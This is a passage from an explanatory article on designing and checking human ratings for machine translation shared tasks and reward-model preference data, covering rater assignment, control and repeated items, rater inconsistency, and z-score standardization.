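The grouping rule also applies to reward models. If one rater scores all the responses to a prompt, that rater's offset cancels when a developer turns the scores into pairs. PRISM and HelpSteer2 both have this property. If responses go out as separate tasks, some pairs will reflect differences between raters rather than between responses. Two equally good answers become "chosen" and "rejected" because a lenient rater scored one and a severe rater scored the other.

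Giving each rater a fair mix of prompts is harder because programmers have to judge the code and German speakers the German answers. Developers can therefore assign prompts at random only within each group.

### How WMT25 divided the work

WMT25's hour-long tasks had roughly equal numbers of words. Each task included several systems, but this does not guarantee that one rater sees every output for a source. An average English news article had 6.7 segments, so rating all 19 translations at 90 seconds per segment would take one person more than three hours, too long for a single task. A study could split this work into several tasks for the same rater, who would then read 19 versions of the same article.

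Kocmi and colleagues also limited the length of tasks for the two language pairs that used MQM, because they were concerned about fatigue. They cut documents after at most 12 source sentences, always at the end of a paragraph, and divided stories into chunks of that size.

Two people produced all 7,562 ratings for English to Ukrainian, while 40 people produced the 7,182 ratings for English to Japanese, or about 180 each. When only two people rate, each person's taste has a large influence on the ranking. Dividing the work among 40 reduces that influence, but each person does only four or five tasks, so chance differences in the tasks they receive matter more. WMT25 therefore added control tasks that every rater for a language completed.

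### More items or more raters per item

A study with a fixed budget can collect one rating for each of many items or several ratings for each of fewer items. Suppose that a system's quality varies from segment to segment with a standard deviation of 15 points, that each rating has an independent random error of 20 points, and that the budget covers *N* ratings per system. If *m* raters score each segment, the standard error of the system's average is

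$$\sqrt{\frac{m \cdot 15^2 + 20^2}{N}}$$

For 400 ratings, the choices look like this:

| Design | Standard error of the system's average | Random error in one segment's average |
|---|---|---|
| 400 segments, 1 rating each | 1.25 | 20.0 |
| 200 segments, 2 ratings each | 1.46 | 14.1 |
| 100 segments, 4 ratings each | 1.80 | 10.0 |

One rating per segment gives the most precise system average whatever the two standard deviations are, because rating a segment again reduces only the random error, while rating a new segment reduces both sources of variation. The simulations by Riley and colleagues agree with the formula. Studies with one rating per item consistently gave more stable rankings than studies with two ratings for each of half as many documents. The researchers add that this result may not hold for less expert raters. With one rating per item, the items can still be divided among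 many raters.

WMT25 nevertheless had every segment rated twice. Kocmi and colleagues wanted to measure how well raters agreed. The second rating also helps with testing automatic metrics, which requires reliable scores for individual segments.

A reward-model developer faces the same choice with less guidance. If raters pick the better response 80% of the time and the budget covers 3,000 judgments, one judgment per pair gives 3,000 training pairs, about 600 of them wrong. Three judgments per pair with a majority vote give 1,000 pairs, about 104 of them wrong. The larger set covers three times as many prompts, but with one judgment per pair nobody can tell an error from an unusual opinion. The developer can compromise by collecting single judgments for most pairs and several for a random subset, much as Community Alignment did with its shared prompts. The subset shows how much raters disagree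 without the developer paying for repeated judgments on every pair.

### WMT26: several outputs at once and dynamic sampling

In March 2026, Kocmi announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* (2026) that raters would use a new contrastive protocol and that people would evaluate all submitted systems, without the preselection by automatic metrics used in 2025. According to the WMT26 website (2026), dynamic sampling would make it possible to evaluate all systems, although the organizers might still exclude obviously broken ones. Raters would use the annotation tool presented in *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026).

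WMT scheduled its 2026 conference for 28 and 29 October in Budapest. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* opens with the findings paper, subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

Dynamic sampling generally means using the ratings collected so far to decide what to rate next. A clearly weak system might need only a few dozen ratings, which leaves more for systems that are close together. This saves money but gives up some of the balance that Riley and colleagues recommend, because systems no longer receive the same number of ratings on the same texts. It could also distort scores in the contrastive format. If strong systems mostly appear next to other strong systems, each loses the roughly half a point that Zouhar and colleagues measured, while weak systems shown together lose nothing. Their experiment avoided this by choosing the translations on each screen at random.

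Reward-model developers could use the same approach to collect more judgments on pairs where the first raters disagree, much as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2.

### Rating open-ended answers

WMT's organizers have also evaluated chatbot answers, where no source text determines what a correct output must contain. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-ended subtask in which language models did tasks such as writing a news article about a new shopping complex. Human raters judged 16 models in 10 languages on the same 46 questions, a total of 7,360 answers.

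The organizers kept ESA and MQM for the translation part of the task. For open-ended answers, raters scored instruction following, naturalness and coherence from 1 to 7. The instructions described four of the seven levels. For instance, a 7 for naturalness meant a native speaker might have written the text, and a 5 meant it had noticeable flaws that did not hinder understanding.

The average scores were close together near the top of the scale, with ten of the 16 models between 5.87 and 6.13. Scoring each criterion separately showed that the models differed more in naturalness than in the other two criteria, and that naturalness was usually the lowest score even for the best models. One overall preference per pair would not have shown this.

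In another part of the task, raters scored summaries of product and restaurant reviews in the same way, with faithfulness and coverage in place of instruction following. The budget allowed only 18 summaries per model in each language. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, two averages of 18 scores must differ by about two thirds of a point to be convincingly different. In most languages, the organizers could distinguish only the weakest model from the other 16, and in Italian they could not distinguish any.

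Showing several answers on one screen might help, as it did for translation, and would be possible in the instruction task because all the models answered the same questions. However, length is an obstacle. The segments in the Japanese experiment had 10 to 120 words, whereas the organizers of the instruction task had raters judge only 46 of the 100 questions, partly because some answers were too long. Raters who must keep three long answers in mind may compare them less carefully than they would three short paragraphs, but neither WMT experiment tested this.

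## Checking raters with control items and repeated items

Even a well-designed task depends on raters reading what they score. Someone paid by the task can move the slider at random, and you can't tell from any single score. Organizers can catch such raters by mixing in control items, whose right answers are known, and repeated items, which should get the same answer both times.

### Degraded translations and exact repeats

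Yvette Graham and colleagues developed the classic check for direct assessment, beginning with *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2013), and described its use with crowdworkers in a 2017 article. A worker scores 100 translations. The task also contains degraded copies of ten of them, in which random words from another text replace a phrase, and exact repeats of another ten. These extra items appear far from the originals, among ordinary translations, so that the worker does not recognize them as tests.

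The organizers then compare the worker's scores for the ten originals with those for the ten degraded copies. If the copies did not score significantly lower, the organizers discard all of that worker's scores. They also check that the worker's scores for the repeated translations do not differ significantly.

A simplified version of the test counts only how often the degraded copy gets the lower score. Someone who guesses gets each pair right half the time, so the chance of getting at least nine out of ten right is

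$$\Pr(X \ge 9) = \frac{\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{11}{1024} \approx 1.1\%$$

A pass mark of eight would let through 5.5% of guessers, slightly more than the 5% that researchers usually accept. The real test also takes into account the size of each difference in score.

The comparison of exact repeats is much easier to pass. Suppose a rater gives one translation 90 and later 50, and gives another 50 and later 90. The first scores and the repeat scores both average 70, so there is no significant difference between them. The comparison detects raters whose standards drift during the task, but not raters who are merely erratic.

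### Why WMT25 dropped the checks

Kocmi and colleagues left such checks out of WMT25 because of their cost and low reliability. They cite *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), in which professional translators rated English-to-German translations using ESA. For every 100 segments, the researchers included 12 control items, each containing a nonsense phrase. For example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Each rater also scored the undamaged version.

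The damaged versions scored 52.6 on average and the originals 79.5. Raters gave the damaged version the lower score in 86% of pairs, but they marked the nonsense as an error only 56% of the time. Under a second procedure, a language model marked likely errors before the raters saw the translation, and the researchers made sure it left the nonsense unmarked. Those raters marked the nonsense more often (71%) but gave the damaged version the lower score less often (76%).

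Ordinary scoring noise could explain many of the failures. If each score has a random error of 20 points, as in the earlier examples, and the true gap is 27 points, the original would score higher only about 83% of the time, close to the 86% that Zouhar and colleagues observed. A rater may notice the nonsense and still fail the check because they gave the original an unusually low score.

The check is a poor way to judge individual professionals because a rater who gets each pair right 86% of the time has only a 58% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. If two of 100 professionals guess and the rest are this accurate, the simplified check will exclude about 43 people, 41 of whom did their work honestly. In a crowd where half the workers guess, about 70% of those excluded will be guessers. The check can therefore be worthwhile on a crowdsourcing platform even if it is wasteful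 at a translation agency.

Control items may also change how raters work. In the AI-assisted procedure, raters accepted 84% of the model's error marks in the document just before a control item and 73% in the document just after it. They apparently trusted the model less after seeing it miss an obvious error.

### The control tasks that replaced them

WMT25 gave every rater for a language pair the same control task, made up of ordinary translations rather than deliberately damaged ones. This kind of task has no known right answers, but organizers can use it to see how raters differ on the same material and to adjust their scores. It takes up a larger share of the work when each rater does fewer tasks. That share was considerable for English to Japanese, where each rater had only four or five tasks.

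Kocmi and colleagues report that the average correlation between pairs of raters on these tasks ranged from 0.17 to 0.96. The last column below gives the difference between the highest and lowest system averages in the full evaluation, including the human translation.

| Language pair | Raters | Correlation on the control task | Gap between best and worst, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 77.6 |
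| English to Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 93.2 |
| English to Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 | 77.0 |
| English to Ukrainian | 2 | 0.64 | 10.5 |
| English to Serbian | 4 | 0.57 | 52.4 |
| English to Estonian | 8 | 0.53 | 50.7 |
| English to Italian | 7 | 0.51 | 26.0 |
| English to Russian | 6 | 0.36 | 27.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 7 | 0.35 | 12.8 |
| English to Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 21.4 |
| English to Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 17.9 |
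| English to Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 9.3 |

High agreement among the Arabic raters does not necessarily mean they were the most careful. Many systems produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and half of the entries averaged below 4 points out of 100. Raters can easily agree when some translations are usable and others are in the wrong variety. Nearly all the Maasai translations were bad, so raters had little to compare except small differences near zero. English to Ukrainian is the main exception, with fairly high agreement even though the systems were close in quality.

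The effect follows from how correlation works. If the quality of the items has standard deviation σ<sub>q</sub> and each rater's error has standard deviation σ<sub>e</sub>, the expected correlation between two raters is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

With an error of 15 points, the correlation is 0.88 for items whose quality varies by 40 points but 0.22 for items whose quality varies by 8, even though the raters are equally precise. A minimum correlation should therefore be used to compare only raters who scored the same items. Correlation also does not reflect offset, so two raters can correlate at 0.96 even if one always scores 20 points lower.

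Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the time raters took nor the number of errors they marked predicted agreement across language pairs. Time and error counts can still reveal a difference in thoroughness. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares two groups that used the same ESA procedure in nearly identical conditions. WMT's raters took a median of 34 seconds per segment and marked 0.65 errors. A group that met stricter qualification requirements took about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. Some of the extra marks could be matters of taste, but a difference this large suggests that choosing raters can matter more than testing them afterwards. Control items with obvious errors won't catch a rater who reads quickly and overlooks subtle mistranslations.

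### Checks in recent crowd studies

Researchers who recruit crowdworkers still use control items, often simpler ones. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), participants labelled posts about well-being in bundles of 30, with three extra items that told them which label to select. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the three. *ConVAWG* (2026) describes a similar check for annotated dialogues, where an on-screen instruction told raters to flag a particular line. Raters who failed more than two checks could be excluded from the analysis.

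With only three items, a rater can more easily pass by guessing. If there were five possible labels, someone clicking at random would get at least two of the three right about 10% of the time, compared with 1.1% for getting at least nine of ten degraded pairs right. Items that tell raters what to answer also test only whether they read the instruction, not whether they can tell a good translation or answer from a bad one.

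WMT appears to have brought control items back in 2026. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the published WMT26 data contain 102,060 ratings by 383 raters, not counting separate pools of tutorial and attention-check items. *Pearmut*, the tool chosen for that evaluation, lets an organizer require a particular score, a particular error mark, or a higher score for a translation than for a deliberately bad version of it. The tool records whether raters pass these checks but doesn't tell them. At the end, it can issue an accept or reject code that a crowdsourcing platform can use when paying workers.

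### Building control items for chatbot responses

All of these checks can be adapted for chatbot responses. For example, a prompt might ask how many kilometres there are in 3 miles, with an explanation. A good response gives about 4.8 kilometres and shows the multiplication by 1.6. The developer can damage this response in several ways to make control items, or show it again unchanged as a repeated item.

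| Control item | Example | Who is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign sentence | Replace the explanation with a sentence about boiling eggs | Raters who do not read the response |
| Factual error | Divide instead of multiplying, and answer 1.9 kilometres | Raters who do not check facts |
| Broken instruction | Leave out the explanation that the prompt asked for | Raters who do not read the prompt |
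| Repeat in reverse order | Show the same two responses again later, with their positions swapped | Erratic raters, and those who favor one position |

If raters compare two responses, the developer can show the original next to the damaged copy, in random order. A rater who guesses again has a 1.1% chance of choosing correctly in at least nine of ten comparisons. If raters score responses one at a time, the original and the copy should appear far apart, because two nearly identical responses in a row would reveal the test.

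Obvious and subtle damage are both useful because they reveal different problems. Raters who miss the sentence about eggs are probably not reading, while those who miss the arithmetic error may be reading attentively but lack the time or knowledge to check. For code, obvious damage might be an answer in the wrong programming language, and subtle damage might be a function that fails on an empty list. A developer might exclude raters who miss the wrong language and stop assigning code to those who miss the empty-list bug.

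The right answer to a control item must not depend on taste. A shortened response is a bad control item because some raters prefer concise answers. A pair in which one response refuses a borderline request and the other complies is also bad, because a rater could fail by disagreeing with the developer about safety. The developer can have several trusted people try the items first and drop any on which they disagree. Control items chosen this way are fairer than the agreement filter NVIDIA and Scale AI used for HelpSteer2, because a rater with unusual opinions can still pass.

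Ten control comparisons add little to a full-time rater's work but a lot to that of a HelpSteer3 rater, who contributed fewer than 19 published judgments on average. Using only three would reduce the added work, but a guesser would get all three right one time in eight. For raters like these, the developer could use a short qualifying test before the paid task, although it won't show whether they remain careful afterwards.

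### Raters who use a language model

A chatbot can spot a misplaced sentence about eggs or follow an instruction to select a certain label, so a correct answer to a control item doesn't prove that the rater did the work. WMT25 told its raters not to use chatbots or other external tools. The team that collected the well-being labels prohibited AI use and also blocked software agents that operate a web browser and flagged participants who selected and copied the text of an item. The team did not let anyone flagged during the comprehension test continue, and it discarded annotations flagged later. They acknowledge that no procedure can rule out AI use entirely. Someone who retypes a post or photographs the screen, for example, would not be flagged for copying.

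Most of the evidence on how often crowdworkers use AI concerns writing tasks. Zouhar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West in which up to 46% of crowdworkers used language models to summarize text. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) covers experiments on detecting and reducing AI use by survey respondents. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) is a survey of researchers, with questions about signs of AI use and the reliability of detection tools. Only researchers whose participants wrote free text receive its detailed questions. AI use is harder to investigate in ratings because a slider position has no writing style.

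Checks for agreement and consistency may even favor raters who secretly use AI. When Zouhar and colleagues openly gave all raters the same AI error marks, the rank correlation between two raters' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53, and the correlation between a rater's original scores and their scores two months later rose from 0.22 to 0.49. Zouhar and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because the marks gave everyone a common starting point. They also note a disadvantage, which is that GPT-4 supplied the marks and the resulting scores ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. If raters secretly consult a chatbot, a reward model could learn that chatbot's preferences from what appear to be unusually reliable human judgments.

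A developer might therefore investigate raters whose repeated scores match almost perfectly as well as those whose scores do not match at all. A perfect match can be innocent. Zouhar and colleagues let raters in their contrastive ESA trial return to earlier items and change their scores, so a conscientious rater could look up the first answer.

### Attentive raters who change their minds

The professionals in the AI-assistance study usually scored the damaged translation lower, so they were attentive enough to notice nonsense. But they were inconsistent about ordinary translations. Without AI hints, their scores two months apart had a correlation of only 0.22. Only repeated items can reveal this inconsistency, and they need to be ordinary items on which a rater might reasonably hesitate.

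*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows one way to include repeated items. Raters labelled 1,000 uses of a rhetorical construction in research papers, divided into two batches. In each batch, each rater saw 40 early items again later, under new identifiers and mixed with unseen items. The researchers used the second answers to measure drift and left them out of their main results.

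Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference datasets need the same treatment. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Converse called such answers non-attitudes, because the respondent had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that some ratings of chatbot responses are also non-attitudes, and looked for them in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets.

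Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a vector, or list of numbers, and used cosine similarity to measure how closely two vectors pointed in the same direction. The similarity threshold was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, whose prompts differ more. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within raters.

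By this criterion, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM median fits poorly with the overall rate of 19.9%. It is closer to the 54.9% found in a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold on a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs. That pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, and a rater should give a good answer and a bad one different scores.

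Even the smaller counts include reasonable differences in ratings. In about half of the 136 PRISM cases, the responses were not identical. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request more harmful than the other in four of them. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies", a rater scored the more harmful request over 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

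The three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms give a fairer estimate. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to nearly the same request in different words. In an additional survey of 15 people, about 13% gave inconsistent scores to equivalent items.

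### Four explanations for an inconsistent score

For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. The scores in these cases differed by 15 to 90 points, 35 on average. They sorted the cases by hand into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
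| Constructed preference: formed on the spot, depending on what the rater notices | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misread the response or misunderstood the task | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A model agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

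Each category calls for a different remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask clearer questions where raters construct preferences, fix the task where there are artifacts, and train on genuine preferences. A rater who finds the reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive another has noticed two real qualities of it. Scoring neutrality and helpfulness separately might make that rater more consistent.

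The classification is less certain than the examples suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference about its content. As expected under this definition, all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, fell into that category. They acknowledge that they could not observe what raters were thinking and that others might classify borderline cases differently. Since they classified only inconsistent scores, the proportions do not measure how many ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes.

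Some of the pairs may have been rated at the same time. The two responses that PRISM participants saw at each later turn came from the same model and could be identical. The message "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" is specific enough that its two identical replies, which the rater scored 100 and 50, probably appeared on one screen. Someone who has to choose between two copies may raise one slider and leave the other near the middle. The difference in scores would then come from a flaw in the interface rather than a change in the rater's opinion.

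### Removing inconsistent raters changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen to harm labels in PluriHarms if a developer removed inconsistent raters. They report that the majority label changes for 18.6% of prompts. To identify the inconsistent raters, they used a broader measure than the seven pairs. Three language models assigned the requests to 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five requests, they calculated

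$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random group of the rater's scores}}$$

The ratio is near 1 when a rater's scores vary as much within the theme as among unrelated requests, and low when the rater scores requests on the same theme alike. Most raters' ratios averaged below 1, and there was no separate group of bad raters. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation, so developers could not use a questionnaire to screen for consistency.

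This ratio doesn't measure the same thing as repeated items. Suppose one rater gives every privacy request an 80, while another gives 10 to a question about how schools store grades and 90 to a request for a particular child's personal details. The first rater has the lower ratio within that theme, but the second may have read the requests more carefully.

The more consistent half of the raters scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between the ratio and a rater's average harm score was −0.65. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the average harm score of the remaining data by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the groups, and a model trained on those scores would probably be more cautious. This could be an improvement if inconsistent raters are lenient because they pay less attention. But if strict raters tend to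 score whole themes as harmful and permissive ones judge each request separately, the filter would remove one side of a real disagreement about values.

The published figure of 18.6% seems to combine two comparisons. To imitate a small project, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with samples from all raters, the label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be 11.3%, while the two counts together make 28, or 18.7%. Most of the requests are borderline by design, so changing the raters would probably flip fewer labels in an ordinary dataset.

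### Objections and the cost of repeated items

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and scored unambiguous items consistently. Complete inattention is therefore an unlikely explanation, although PluriHarms raters could still have lost concentration while rating 150 requests.

Existing statistical models may already be able to handle noisy raters, for example by estimating each person's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could be extended, but argue that a single noise term would treat a meaningless score for a greeting the same way as a changeable opinion about a controversial question. They also argue that random noise should cancel out, whereas inconsistency in PluriHarms is associated with lower harm scores. This second argument depends on the inconsistency ratio, so it is weaker if the ratio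 partly measures strictness.

A more practical objection is that repeats cost money. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgment, and 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, so at a 5% repeat rate each rater has to judge at least 300 to 400 items. Even with 15 repeats, a rater whose true consistency is 80% could easily appear to be anywhere from 60% to 100% consistent.

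Few crowdworkers do that much. A HelpSteer2 rater, with about 64 retained helpfulness scores, would see three to five repeats at the recommended rate, and a HelpSteer3 rater would see one. That is too few to judge an individual rater, but repeats from 1,000 people would give the developer a good estimate of the group's consistency and show which kinds of prompt they rate least consistently.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that human ratings may matter less as developers train more on answers that software can verify, and that inconsistency may be less common in datasets other than the two they studied. They also leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Researchers could not answer that question with PluriHarms alone, because its raters judged requests and never saw a response.

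## Standardizing each rater's scores

A rater who passes every control item may still score 10 points lower than an equally careful colleague. Removing that rater would waste good work, so from 2017 WMT's organizers adjusted the scores instead. They converted each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the rater's own average. They stopped doing this in 2023 because it could remove real differences between systems along with differences between raters.

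### The z-score

If *m*<sub>j</sub> is the mean of all the scores that rater *j* gave and *t*<sub>j</sub> is their standard deviation, the z-score for item *i* is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - m_j}{t_j}$$

Suppose two raters score the same three translations.

| | Translation 1 | Translation 2 | Translation 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
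| Severe rater | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| z-score, either rater | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The raw scores differ by 30 to 50 points, but the z-scores are identical. The equation for a single score, *s*<sub>ij</sub> = *b*<sub>j</sub> + *a*<sub>j</sub>(*q*<sub>i</sub> + *d*<sub>ij</sub>) + *e*<sub>ij</sub>, explains why. Leave out disagreement and random error for a moment, and write *q̄*<sub>j</sub> and *σ*<sub>j</sub> for the mean and standard deviation of the quality of the items that rater *j* saw. The rater's mean score is then *b*<sub>j</sub> + *a*<sub>j</sub>*q̄*<sub>j</sub> and the standard deviation is *a*<sub>j</sub>*σ*<sub>j</sub>, so

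$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i - \bar q_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Standardizing removes each rater's offset and scale, but the resulting z-scores depend on the average quality of the items the rater saw and the spread in their quality. Z-scores from different raters are therefore comparable only if both properties are the same for every rater.

Random error increases the standard deviation of a rater's scores. If the quality of the items has a standard deviation of 10 points, standardization turns a real difference of 10 points into 0.89 for a rater whose errors have a standard deviation of 5, and into 0.45 for one whose errors have a standard deviation of 20. This gives erratic raters less influence, which is usually desirable. Standardization also removes any opinion that applies to all of a rater's items, so someone who sincerely thinks most chatbot answers are poor ends up with the same average as everyone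 else.

### How WMT calculated its rankings

Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, rebuilt the scoring code for the direct-assessment years and reproduced nearly all the official rankings from 2018 to 2020. The calculation went as follows:

1. Discard tasks that failed the quality checks, and any rater who gave every item the same score. Such a rater has a standard deviation of zero, so the formula would divide by zero.
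2. Calculate each remaining rater's mean and standard deviation from all of that rater's scores, including those for control items.
3. Convert the scores to z-scores.
4. Set aside the control items, except for repeats of real translations. If a system's translation of a segment has several scores, average them, so that the segment counts no more than any other.
5. Average the segment scores for each system and put the systems in order.

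Standardization has to come before averaging, because an average of two people's scores no longer has a single rater's offset to remove.

Control items are included in step 2, so they can affect the scores of ordinary translations. In an example from Knowles, a rater gives four sentences 25, 50, 50 and 75, and the z-score for a 50 is 0. If the four scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, perhaps because one translation was deliberately damaged, the z-score for the 50 rises to 0.39. If they are 25, 50, 75 and 100, perhaps because one was a good human translation, the z-score falls to −0.39.

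### When raters see items of different quality

Suppose two equally strict raters score different systems. One gives system A's translations 90, 85 and 80, and the other gives system B's translations 60, 55 and 50. The raw averages are 85 and 55. After standardization, both sets of scores become 1, 0 and −1, so the systems tie despite a real gap of 30 points. The scores alone can't show whether the gap came from the systems or the raters. As Knowles points out, that would take some shared basis for comparison.

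Usually each rater sees some of both systems, and only part of the gap disappears. Let one rater score a share *p* of A's outputs and 1 − *p* of B's, while the other rater does the rest, with equal workloads. If *D* is the real gap between the systems and *b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub> is the difference between the raters' offsets, the errors in the measured gap are

$$\text{raw scores: } (2p-1)(b_1-b_2) \qquad\qquad \text{after subtracting each rater's mean: } -(2p-1)^2 D$$

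Both errors are zero when the shares are equal. In the earlier example of unbalanced assignment, with shares of 70% and 30%, the gap between the raw averages was wrong by 4 points. At the same shares, subtracting each rater's mean removes 16% of the real gap, which is 0.6 points for systems 4 points apart and 4.8 points for systems 30 points apart. Standardization is therefore better than raw scores when raters differ greatly and systems are close, and worse when the reverse is true.

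In a contest with many systems, a very weak system lowers the mean of every rater who scores it, which raises the z-scores of the other systems those raters scored. If two good systems are close in quality, the one that more often shares a rater with the weak system will rank higher.

### Rankings that change when one system leaves

Knowles tested for this effect by removing systems from the WMT data and recalculating the z-scores. If standardization corrected only for differences between raters, the remaining systems should have stayed in the same order.

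In 21 of the evaluations, raters scored isolated sentences, and almost every task of about 100 items included all the systems. In the other 25, which followed a change WMT made in 2019, raters scored sentences within documents, each translated by a single system. A task had room for only a few documents, so it could not include every system. In the English-to-Lithuanian evaluation, for instance, one system appeared in 51 tasks but shared only 23 to 31 of them with each of the other systems.

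The table shows how many evaluations had a change in the order of the remaining systems, and how many had a change in the significance clusters. WMT divides a ranking into these clusters according to its statistical tests.

| Removed from the data | New order, isolated sentences | New order, documents | New clusters, isolated sentences | New clusters, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 12 of 25 |
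| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 3 of 21 | 10 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 10 of 25 |

Removing a system also removes data, which could itself make a ranking less stable. Knowles therefore ran a version of the test that kept every rating but divided the human translations' raw scores by a number from 1.25 to 10, to simulate replacing them with a worse system. The document-based rankings again changed more often.

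In the 2020 English-to-German evaluation, a system called AFRL ranked above one called PROMT_NMT, but not significantly. Knowles then lowered the scores of the human translations, leaving both systems' raw scores unchanged. Dividing the human translations' scores by 1.25 or 1.5 made AFRL significantly better. Dividing by 2 made PROMT_NMT significantly better, and dividing by 4 or 10 left it ahead, but not significantly. This was an unusually dramatic case, with several human translations and only about 1,124 ratings per system. But in the Chinese-to-English evaluation, with about 2,035 ratings per system, the top system was also no longer the sole winner once the human translations' scores were lowered enough.

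Knowles counted any change in the order of systems, and many of the changes were small, such as two close systems trading places. Part of the problem also came from record-keeping. For translations out of English, WMT's annotation tool identified the task but not the person, so the organizers had standardized each task as if it came from a different rater. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the human translations also changed the order in all seven document-based evaluations that crowdworkers did in 2020.

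These tests show that the rankings depended on which systems appeared together, but not which ranking was right. Raw averages might also have been unfair, because raters did not always score the same documents for every system. Some English-to-Lithuanian documents received low scores for nearly every system, so a system could get a low average because raters happened to score its translations of those documents.

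### Differences that a z-score cannot remove

WMT first used control tasks in 2022, for six language pairs, with up to 100 segments each. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) used them to compare groups of 8 to 17 raters on the same material.

One English-to-Japanese rater never gave a score below 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. Standardization can correct for that difference, but it only shifts and stretches a rater's scores, so it keeps the shape of their distribution. The shapes differed, since some raters gave mostly very high or very low scores and others used the middle of the scale. One rater put 98 of 100 scores in three narrow bands, at 98 to 100, 66 to 69 and 31 to 34, close to tick marks on the slider. Standardization cannot recover the finer distinctions this rater did not make.

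Another rater gave 100 scores, all between 83 and 87. Their standard deviation is about 0.8, so a one-point difference, which may be as little as six pixels, becomes a difference of 1.3 in the z-score. A rater whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 would have to move the slider 26 points for the same effect. If the narrow-range rater was making fine but careful distinctions, this is a fair correction. If the rater thought all the translations were about equally good, standardization makes small slider movements look like strong preferences.

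Standardizing a rater's scores with one mean and one standard deviation also doesn't change their correlation with another rater's scores. Across the six language pairs, the median rank correlation between two raters ranged from 0.14 (English to Chinese) to 0.48 (English to Czech). In the Japanese group, the pairs of raters with the lowest correlations included raters who gave only high scores or used only a few values.

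#### Scores near 100

Good translations often get scores at or near 100, where raters have no room to separate them. Suppose one rater gives nine translations 100 and one 80, while another gives seven translations 100 and three 80. The first rater's 100 becomes a z-score of 0.32 and the second rater's becomes 0.62, so a perfect score counts almost twice as much if it comes from the rater who found more faults. An 80 becomes −2.85 for the first rater and −1.45 for the second. This is reasonable if both raters had equally good translations, but not if the second received worse ones.

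Knowles and Lo suggest replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores), because extreme scores affect them less. This would not help with the rater who gave nine scores of 100, because that rater's interquartile range would be zero and the formula would again divide by zero.

#### Coarse scales

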